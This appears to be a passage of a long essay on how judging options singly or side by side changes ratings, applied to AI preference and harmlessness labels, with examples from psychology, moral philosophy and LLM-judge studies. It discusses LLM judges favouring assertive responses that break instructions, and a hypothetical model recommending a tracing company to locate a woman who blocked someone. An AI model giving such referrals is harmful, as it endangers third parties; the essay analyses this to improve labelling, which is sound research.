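In another test, the models ranked three responses at a time, and the researchers replaced one of them. For the larger model, this reversed the ranking of the other two in 7.1% of cases when the replaced response came last in the list, and in 13.5% when it came first. Order also matters for pairs. In the main experiments, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results, and they left out OpenAI's GPT models partly because they had a strong position bias. A developer who shows each pair in only one order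 would have this bias on top of any effect of tone.

### Important differences and unimportant ones

These results seem to contradict the psychological research, in which people who compared CD changers gave more weight to sound quality and people who compared charities gave more weight to lives saved. Why would comparison bring out important features for people but tone for language models?

The results differ partly because the researchers chose different kinds of pairs. Hsee's CD changers differed a great deal in something people cared about. In the formatting experiment with equally good responses, the responses differed only in the distracting feature, so any preference had to depend on it. The same was true when models compared equally qualified job candidates and chose women slightly more often.

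The features that are hard to judge alone aren't always the most important ones. An assertive tone could be an example, since a reader may not notice how confident an answer is until a more hesitant one appears beside it.

Neither point fully explains why the models preferred assertive responses that broke the instructions. A judge comparing two responses has twice as many instructions to check, and it may judge by tone instead if it can't keep track of them all. Sezer and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why people who compared others side by side neglected intentions. If this is right, letting the models check each response before choosing should reduce the effect of tone, and more capable models should be less prone to it. The four models date from 2024, and the two small ones are very weak by current standards. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama flipped more often than the 3-billion-parameter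 one, so size alone didn't help.

Comparison can also make judgments more reliable. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both singly and in pairs, and they agreed more when judging pairs on nearly every attribute. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, which fits the idea that comparison helps most when the criteria are vague. Greater agreement doesn't prove that the experts were attending to the right things, though, since raters can also agree because they all prefer the more confident answer.

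### Language models that rate outcomes alone and together

The cleanest test of evaluation mode in language models is about money. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate, from −50 to 50, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts in three ways: with each amount in a separate prompt, with their own earlier ratings visible, and with all the amounts in one list.

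The researchers described the ratings with a curve in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power, ρ. If ρ is 1, winning ten times as much feels ten times as good, while if ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly matters.

| How the models rated the amounts | ρ | How much stronger a tenfold amount feels |
|---|---|---|
| **Each alone** | 0.16 to 0.20 | About 1.5 times |
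| **With earlier ratings in view** | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2 to 4 times |
| **All together** | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7 to 10 times |

The last column follows from the values of ρ. The pattern looks much like people's insensitivity to the number of birds or polar bears, and it also weakens when the judge can compare. The response scale never changed, so it can't explain the difference. A second study, about gains and losses on shares, gave the same pattern.

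The condition in the middle row is the closest to how raters of AI responses usually work. The models' ratings varied much more between runs there. In some runs the ratings were almost proportional to the amounts, while in others they barely differed between small amounts and large ones.

A larger win still got a higher rating than a smaller one in every condition, so this isn't a joint-separate reversal. The models' treatment of gains and losses came closer to one. Kimi rated gains as stronger than equal losses when it saw each amount alone, but rated losses as slightly stronger when it saw all the amounts together. For GPT-5-nano, the difference between gains and losses disappeared when it saw the amounts together. Marks and Vollberg showed the models many amounts at once, which gives more information about the range than a single second case would.

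An earlier study, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), gave a language model Hsee's story about the $45 scarf and the $55 coat. The model rated the giver of the scarf as more generous, as people do, but the effect was far larger. The study presented the gifts only separately, so it doesn't show whether comparing them would have changed the model's ratings. The model may also have learned Hsee's well-known result from its training data.

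### Moral datasets with both formats

Several large datasets contain both single verdicts and comparisons on moral questions, but researchers built them for other purposes, and none can show whether the format changes people's standards.

For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had cast about 627,000 votes on who was in the wrong. The researchers also shortened the story titles to brief descriptions of actions, paired them at random, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to say which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers said that telling a family to keep a toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

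An action might look bad in one part of *Scruples* and fine in the other for many reasons. The forum members read the whole story, including the author's excuses, while the workers saw only a phrase. The two groups were also different people answering different questions, since someone can do something slightly unethical without being the person in the wrong. But the random pairs force people to compare unrelated kinds of behaviour, which raters of AI responses seldom have to do. If other workers rated the same phrases one at a time, the dataset could become a useful test of the format's effect.

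Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments, inherits these limits. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgments, most of them about single situations. The comparisons in its training data came from *Scruples*.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBench*, asked language models whether they agreed with single moral statements, then showed them pairs and asked which statement was more moral. The two parts use different scoring rules, so their results can't be subtracted from each other. In the comparisons, the benchmark counts a model as correct if it picks the statement that people rated higher on average when they judged each one alone. If people's rankings reverse when they see both statements, a model that predicted their comparisons perfectly would lose marks.

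*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the dataset most relevant to the question about harmlessness. Crowdworkers first labelled single responses as safe or unsafe, and workers then ranked responses to the same prompt by harmlessness. Two workers agreed on 82% of the safety labels but only 61% of the harmlessness preferences. This is the opposite of the result for the paintings, perhaps because it is fairly easy to see that a response is unsafe and harder to say which of two unsafe responses is worse.

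The most important reversals can't be found in this dataset, however. The workers who ranked responses could already see the safety labels and had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one. They could flag a label they thought was wrong, but the researchers corrected the data after such flags. A worker who would have called a response unsafe when judging it alone, but preferred it to a "safe" one, couldn't ordinarily record that preference.

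No published study of harm, safety or moral judgment seems to meet the full test described at the start of this section. The experiments on funding cancer programmes kept the rating scale the same and showed that comparison changed people's ethical ratings, but they weren't about AI responses and didn't measure how often people contradict themselves.

### Predictions for harmlessness labels

The psychological research does suggest what such a study might find. The following are predictions, and nobody seems to have tested them on harmlessness labels:

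| Feature of the response | Scored alone | Scored side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity of the harm** | Raters separate serious harms from very serious ones only weakly | Severity gets more weight |
| **Number of people affected** | The number has little effect | A large difference in numbers gets more weight |
| **Indirect assistance, such as naming someone who will do the harm** | Raters are lenient | Raters are less lenient if the indirect response leads to more harm |
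| **Rude wording** | Rudeness lowers the score a lot | Rudeness gets less weight compared with severity |

The last prediction depends on rudeness being easy to judge alone, like the torn cover of a dictionary. The prediction about indirect assistance is less certain when the harm is equal, because most of the leniency towards the company that sold its drug remained when people compared the cases. Harm ratings might also move closer together without changing order, since the replications of Hsee's experiments mostly found shifts in the weight people gave to attributes without a full reversal.

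A researcher could test two of these predictions with four responses to a request for help with reading other people's private messages. Two would explain how to read a flatmate's messages and two how to read a thousand strangers' messages, with one response in each pair polite and the other rude. Suppose that raters take off 2 points for rudeness and 1 for the extra victims when they score the responses one at a time. The polite response that endangers a thousand people would then score higher than the rude one that endangers a flatmate. If they still take off 2 points for rudeness side by side but take off 3 for the extra victims, the order reverses. The ratio between the two deductions is more informative than either deduction alone, because comparison might just make people use more of the scale.

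The findings of Tripathi and colleagues point the other way. If comparison amplifies tone, rudeness should count against a response more, relative to the number of victims, when responses are judged side by side. Both accounts could be right about different features or different raters, since rudeness isn't the same as assertiveness and people may not behave like language models. The test should also include a choice between the same responses. According to the prominence principle, people give extra weight to whatever they consider most important when they choose, so a shift towards severity that appeared only in choices would not be an effect of comparison.

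Length would need a similar check, because detailed instructions for causing harm tend to be longer than vague ones. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people assess legal work, offers a method. Its researchers regenerated the weaker document in each pair to reverse which document was longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 such pairs.

The evaluability hypothesis also predicts that good guidelines will bring the two formats closer together. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, for example, defines severity levels for harm. A minor harm briefly affects individuals, who can recover without outside help, while a severe one often affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to deal with. A rater who knows these levels can compare a response with them even when no other response is in view, like the students who knew the range of sound quality for CD changers. Rating the four responses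 about private messages with and without such guidelines would show whether guidelines can substitute for a second response.

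## Which way of judging gives the better moral judgment

Suppose a study did find that raters rank responses one way when they score them singly and another way when they see them together. The developer would still have to decide which ranking to train on. Take a user who explains that his brother's former girlfriend has moved house and blocked the brother's number. The user asks how his brother could find her address, and a model produces two responses:

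- **Rude but safe:** The model refuses, calls the question creepy and tells the user he is a fool for getting involved.
- **Polite but harmful:** The model sympathises with the brother and recommends a company that could trace her new address.

In the second response, the model doesn't find the woman itself, and the user isn't the one looking for her. A rater who sees one response at a time might start from 7 points and take off 3 for the refusal's rudeness and 2 for the referral, so the refusal scores 4 and the referral 5. Side by side, the same rater might take off 2 for the rudeness and 4 for the referral, so the refusal scores 5 and the referral 3. These invented numbers follow the pattern in the research on indirect harm, although the scores of the AI raters that overweighted tone might change in the opposite direction.

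### Does a reversal prove a mistake?

The refusal can't be both more and less harmful than the referral. If the rater answered the same question about the same facts each time, one of the rankings must be wrong. But people sometimes answer slightly different questions when they judge cases alone and when they judge them side by side. A rater who sees only the referral may judge how harmful it is compared with other polite, helpful answers, just as someone who calls an eagle large means large for a bird.

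Even when two rankings genuinely contradict each other, showing that one is mistaken takes a standard outside both. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) calls an inconsistency internal if something irrelevant changed people's preferences, and substantive if people failed to choose what was best for them. A joint-separate reversal is only an internal inconsistency, so it doesn't show which ranking to give up.

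The hiring experiment had a standard for correct answers, because employers could be right or wrong about a candidate's next score. Most of the moral experiments had no such standard. Harmlessness labels fall in between, since a developer can write down what counts as harm. If the label should record whether a response does or assists harm, and the guidelines treat rudeness as minor, the rater who scored the referral higher made a mistake. That conclusion rests on the guidelines, not on the rater's later change of ranking.

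### The case for comparison

Sunstein and colleagues propose testing the coherence of legal judgments by asking whether several that each seemed sensible alone still make sense together. They argue that people who judge cases in isolation create a pattern that "they would themselves reject" if they could see all of it. They also think that most people usually prefer to judge with more cases in view and have more confidence in the result. This argument relies on whether people endorse their own verdicts, so it doesn't require comparison to reveal any moral truth. The rater in the example would probably want to change the scores after seeing them together.

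But when they answered their critics, Sunstein and colleagues said that people don't look for incoherence across categories and don't mind it very much when someone points it out. They doubt that a presidential candidate would attract much attention with a speech proving that punitive awards in some kinds of cases are far too low compared with awards in others. This indifference helps explain why incoherent penalties last so long. It also makes it less clear that people would firmly reject the pattern. Researchers could check by showing people their own separate and joint verdicts and asking which they stand by.

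Side-by-side judgment is easiest to defend when one option is plainly worse. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* describes an experiment by the economist John List with two packages of baseball cards. One contained ten valuable cards, and the other contained ten valuable cards plus three cheaper ones. Inexperienced traders would pay more for the smaller package when they saw only one package, but more for the larger when they saw both. Experienced traders also reversed, though less sharply. The separate prices are hard to defend, since anyone who dislikes the cheaper cards can throw them away. The two AI responses are a harder case because each is better in one respect.

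Bazerman and Joshua Greene, in *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010), argue more broadly that comparison shows people what they give up by following their moral rules. They describe two arrangements for organ donation. Under one, your heart goes to a patient if you die in an accident, and you have a 90% chance of getting a heart if you ever need one. Under the other, you are buried with your heart, and your chance of getting one is 45%. Someone who thinks only about being buried intact might object to donation. If they compare the two arrangements, they can see that choosing burial halves their own chance of a transplant. Bazerman and Greene conclude that people rely too much on moral rules when they consider options separately, and that considering options together brings them closer to their reflective preferences.

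Bazerman and Greene were replying to *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules*, in which Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels doubted that calculating costs and benefits is better than following rules, except in the narrow range of cases where people can clearly foresee the consequences. Bennis, Medin and Bartels answered in *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes*. They asked how a researcher can know that someone's "underlying preferences" favour pushing a man off a footbridge if that person refuses to do it and sees no mistake in refusing.

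The argument for comparison is circular if "reflective preferences" just means the preferences people have when they compare. Bennis and colleagues also object that experiments make participants ignore whatever the researcher left out of the story. A rule against helping people trace women who have blocked them might reflect long experience with what such people go on to do, even if a rater comparing two responses can't name the likely consequences.

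The dispute is hard to settle with experiments, as Bartels (2008) shows. When people judged each decision in isolation, their approval of harmful decisions depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they evaluated both choices at once, the total harm affected their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. Someone who thinks only consequences matter will call this an improvement, while someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will conclude that comparison made people overlook something important. Comparison does not always favour minimising total harm, since Barak-Corren and colleagues found that it also led some people to refuse to do harm at all.

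### Differences that nobody notices later

People often choose by comparing and then live with one result. Hsee tells a story about a man who compared two pairs of speakers in a shop, noticed that one pair sounded slightly better, and bought it even though it was ugly. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he saw the speakers every day, and he soon moved them to the basement.

Hsee and Zhang call this *distinction bias*. People who compare options overestimate how much the difference between them will affect anyone's happiness later. Someone who sees one value alone can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad it is. The theory therefore predicts that comparison will exaggerate differences of degree, such as a salary of $60,000 versus $70,000, but not differences in kind, such as an interesting job versus a tedious one.

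In one experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be with each of four sales figures. The others each rated only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing all four | Happiness when seeing only one |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| **80** | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| **160** | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| **240** | 8.54 | 7.86 |

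Students who compared four sales figures for their poems expected to be much happier with 240 sales than with 80. Those who saw only one figure rated their happiness about the same whether it was 80, 160 or 240. The students who compared figures may have spread out their ratings partly to rank the four figures, and the sales were hypothetical for both groups.

A study with real experiences is more convincing. It involved 243 students at a university in China, and the task was to write about either a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% of those who chose for themselves picked the failure and the larger chocolate. So did about 65% of those who chose for another student, although they knew that the other student would never hear about the alternative. But among students who were given only one option, those with the success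 and the smaller chocolate were much happier (2.41 against −0.71, on a scale from −4 to 4). The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it. In a further group of 33, about two-thirds predicted that the failure with the larger chocolate would make other students happier, so the choosers seem to have predicted wrongly and not just pursued some other goal.

In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. They reproduced the result about poems but not the one about lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and they call the support for distinction bias mixed. They did not repeat the chocolate experiment.

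Hsee and Zhang apply the theory to lawyers, parents and policymakers, who compare options for people who will live with only one. They also cite a 1986 argument by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler that theorists can become preoccupied with factors that hardly affect consumers' sense of fairness, because theorists compare scenarios while consumers usually judge one event at a time. Raters of AI responses could have the same problem. For example, a rater may prefer one response for a slightly warmer phrase, even though a user who saw only the other response wouldn't notice its absence.

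This is a good argument about tone, but it works less well for harm. Happiness in the chocolate experiment existed only in the eater's experience, but 200,000 dead birds are worse than 2,000 however anyone feels about them. In the worked example, the woman will never read either response, and her danger doesn't depend on which responses the user could compare. The theory also gives little reason to distrust the comparison, because helping the brother find her and refusing differ in kind. Distinction bias would be a better reason to ignore a small difference in rudeness between two refusals.

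### Choosing the second case

*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) argues that neither way of judging is reliable. People who judge one option alone can neglect an important feature because they don't know how to assess it. People who compare options can give too much weight to a feature that has little effect on anyone's life, or to one that the particular contrast exaggerates, so more information doesn't guarantee a better decision. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) illustrates this with the dictionaries. The one with 20,000 entries might be worse for most purposes because it is harder to carry and slower to search, but the number looks like an obvious advantage next to 10,000.

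Anyone who controls what people see can exploit these weaknesses. A seller whose product will appear alone can emphasise a strength that people can judge, such as an intact cover, and state its weakness as a number they can't interpret. A seller whose product will appear next to a rival's can invite a comparison on a feature that only sounds important. In Marginal Revolution's example, a seller advertises a computer screen with 1.073 billion colour combinations against a competitor's 16.7 million, and says much less about a battery that lasts six hours instead of eight.

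A developer could steer harmlessness labels in the same way. The polite referral looks mild next to a response that gives the woman's address, and the rude refusal looks needlessly nasty next to a courteous refusal that offers advice on talking to the brother. Both labels would be correct for their own pairs. But if the dataset contained many pairs like these, the referral would often win and the rude refusal would often lose, even though no rater had compared the two. A reward model that learned mostly from tone in such pairs might score the referral higher than the rude refusal. This could also happen by accident, because the pairs usually depend on what a model happens to generate.

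The writer at Marginal Revolution would still rather have full information and work out what matters, but admits that this preference may also be a bias. It seems reasonable for a shopper, who can look up a product's battery life, but a rater sees only the responses the developer provides. Sunstein thinks a global evaluation would be much better in the right circumstances, but is often not feasible.

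Even if judging cases alone and judging them side by side are both unreliable, they may fail at different rates or on different cases. A developer could therefore look more closely at cases where the two disagree. This wouldn't catch errors common to both, such as those of a rater who doesn't know that stalkers use tracing companies.

### Reflective equilibrium and cases with several options

Many moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium*. They go back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles, revising each until they fit together. The method doesn't necessarily favour comparison. A person has to consider two judgments together to notice that they conflict, but a judgment about one case can still be a good starting point. Rawls wanted people to start from judgments they had made calmly, with confidence and without a personal stake,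 and people can do that whether they judge cases alone or side by side.

Reflective equilibrium also doesn't determine which judgment to revise. The rater who gave the referral 5 and the refusal 4 could lower the first score, raise the second, or decide that the guidelines give too little weight to the harm of insults. The order of the cases might influence that decision. Philosophers in the trolley experiments were more likely to rate the two acts the same when they judged the switch case second, so two people with the same initial intuitions could settle on different principles if they saw the cases in different orders.

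Peter Unger gave a more direct defence of comparison in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). He thought that cases with only two options often distort people's moral reactions, and that adding options reveals what people really value. In one of his examples, an empty trolley is heading for six people. You can do nothing, divert it so that it kills three others, cause a collision that kills two, or send a heavy man on roller skates into its path, which stops it but kills him. People who would refuse to use the man if the only alternative were to do nothing may think that using him is the best of the four options. Unger takes this as evidence that their refusal in the simpler case was a mistake. But in the study by Barak-Corren and colleagues, fewer than half of the participants given three options chose to drop the man.

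The philosopher Frances Kamm's work suggests another explanation, that an extra option can change what is permissible. Suppose it would be wrong to stop a trolley by pushing a man into it and breaking his leg, but permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill him. If you would otherwise divert it, pushing him may become permissible, because he breaks a leg instead of dying. Kamm calls this *secondary permissibility*. Someone who approves of the push when both options are available therefore need not approve of it when diverting the trolley is impossible.

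Kamm also argues that the moral weight of a factor can depend on the other facts of the case. In 1975, James Rachels described one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Kamm's view is that this doesn't follow, because a difference that doesn't matter in one pair of cases may matter in another. If she is right, there may be no fixed number of points that raters should take off for rudeness. An insult could be a serious wrong in a reply to someone grieving and a trivial one in a refusal to help a stalker.

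However, this doesn't justify every change in a rater's weights. Kamm's argument is about the facts of a case and the options open to the person acting. Showing the rater a second response doesn't change the first response or its likely effects, though it can reveal what else the model could have done. A courteous refusal is evidence that the rude one was unnecessarily rude. That is relevant to how well the model behaved, but not to how much danger the woman is in.

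There might also be no fact about which of two options is better. Philosophers who believe in *incommensurable values* often argue from small improvements. Suppose you can't say whether you would be better off as a lawyer or as a musician. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer should make that career better, but you still can't say which is better. So perhaps neither career is better and they aren't equal either. A reversal between such options wouldn't have to be a mistake, because neither ranking was correct. Ordinary uncertainty could produce the same reaction to the $100, though, so a reversal can't show that two values are incommensurable.

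Sunstein and colleagues have a more modest explanation for why harms can seem impossible to compare. People describe different kinds of harm in different terms, and the number of animals that died, for example, is irrelevant to a personal injury. They think people still agree often enough to test whether judgments are coherent. Bazerman and Greene add that refusing to compare values doesn't avoid the trade-off. A society that won't put a price on life still sets one implicitly when it decides how much to spend on safety. Similarly, a developer who can't say how bad rudeness is compared with helping a stalker will still train a model that treats one as worse.

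### Fitting the mode to the purpose

Sunstein concludes that whether to judge cases alone or side by side depends on the goal, such as making consumers better off, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. Bennis and colleagues take a similar view of the choice between calculation and moral rules. They would rather study which ways of deciding work in which settings than look for one that is best overall.

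Hsee and Zhang give practical advice of this kind. Someone buying speakers should listen to each pair in a different room, write down an impression, and have a cup of tea in between, because they will later hear only the pair they buy. But someone buying a dress for a party should compare dresses, since the other guests will. A college admissions officer who wants the students with the most academic potential should also compare, because the aim is to identify them accurately, not to give anyone a pleasant experience.

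This advice is sensible when the purpose is clear. But moral judgments often have several purposes, and people can disagree about the purposes as much as about the cases. A person might judge a drug company to decide whether to trust it, to punish it or to set a rule for other companies. Someone who wants a lenient verdict could wait for the results and then pick the purpose that supports it. The same difficulty arose with "want" and "should" options, and the remedy is again to settle the purpose before collecting any judgments.

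An AI response also affects different people in different ways. The user experiences the tone of one response. The woman whose address the brother wants never reads it but may suffer the consequences. The developer chooses how the model will answer everyone who asks something similar.

### What each view recommends for labels

The four views lead to different ways of collecting labels:

| View | The rude refusal and the polite referral | Labels to collect |
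|---|---|---|
| **Comparison is better** | The refusal is less harmful, because the comparison makes the danger to the woman clear | Pairs, including some from different requests, with a chance for raters to revise their verdicts |
| **Judging alone is better** | Raters should judge each response by the effects it would have, and ignore slight differences in wording | Ratings from people who each see one response, or who take breaks between responses |
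| **Neither is reliable** | The verdict may depend on which other responses appear | Both formats, with varied comparisons and a review of cases where the formats disagree |
| **The purpose decides** | The referral is better in tone and worse in harm | Single ratings for tone and for breaches of a safety line, and comparisons for deciding how to rank harms |

Users mostly read one response at a time, so single ratings are probably the better guide to whether they will find an answer insulting. But the total harm a policy causes can't be seen in any one conversation. Suppose a million people a year make requests like the brother's, and 1% of polite referrals lead to someone being stalked. A policy of making such referrals would contribute to 10,000 stalking cases a year. Each user would see only a courteous answer, and a rater who scored that answer alone might take off 2 points. A developer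 choosing between policies has good reason to compare their total harm, even though no user will see that comparison.

A developer could therefore use comparisons to write the guidelines and single ratings to apply them. The people writing the guidelines would compare many kinds of harm, vary which cases appear together, and decide how serious rudeness is relative to help with stalking. Raters would then judge each response on its own against the guidelines, so their verdicts would depend less on which other response appeared beside it. Any mistake in the guidelines would carry over to every label made with them, so the developer would still need some raters to judge without them.

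The best response to the brother's request is a polite refusal, but the ranking of the two flawed responses, the rude refusal and the referral, still matters for training. If a model learns from the labels that an insult is worse than a referral, it may avoid sounding harsh by giving people some of the help it should refuse.
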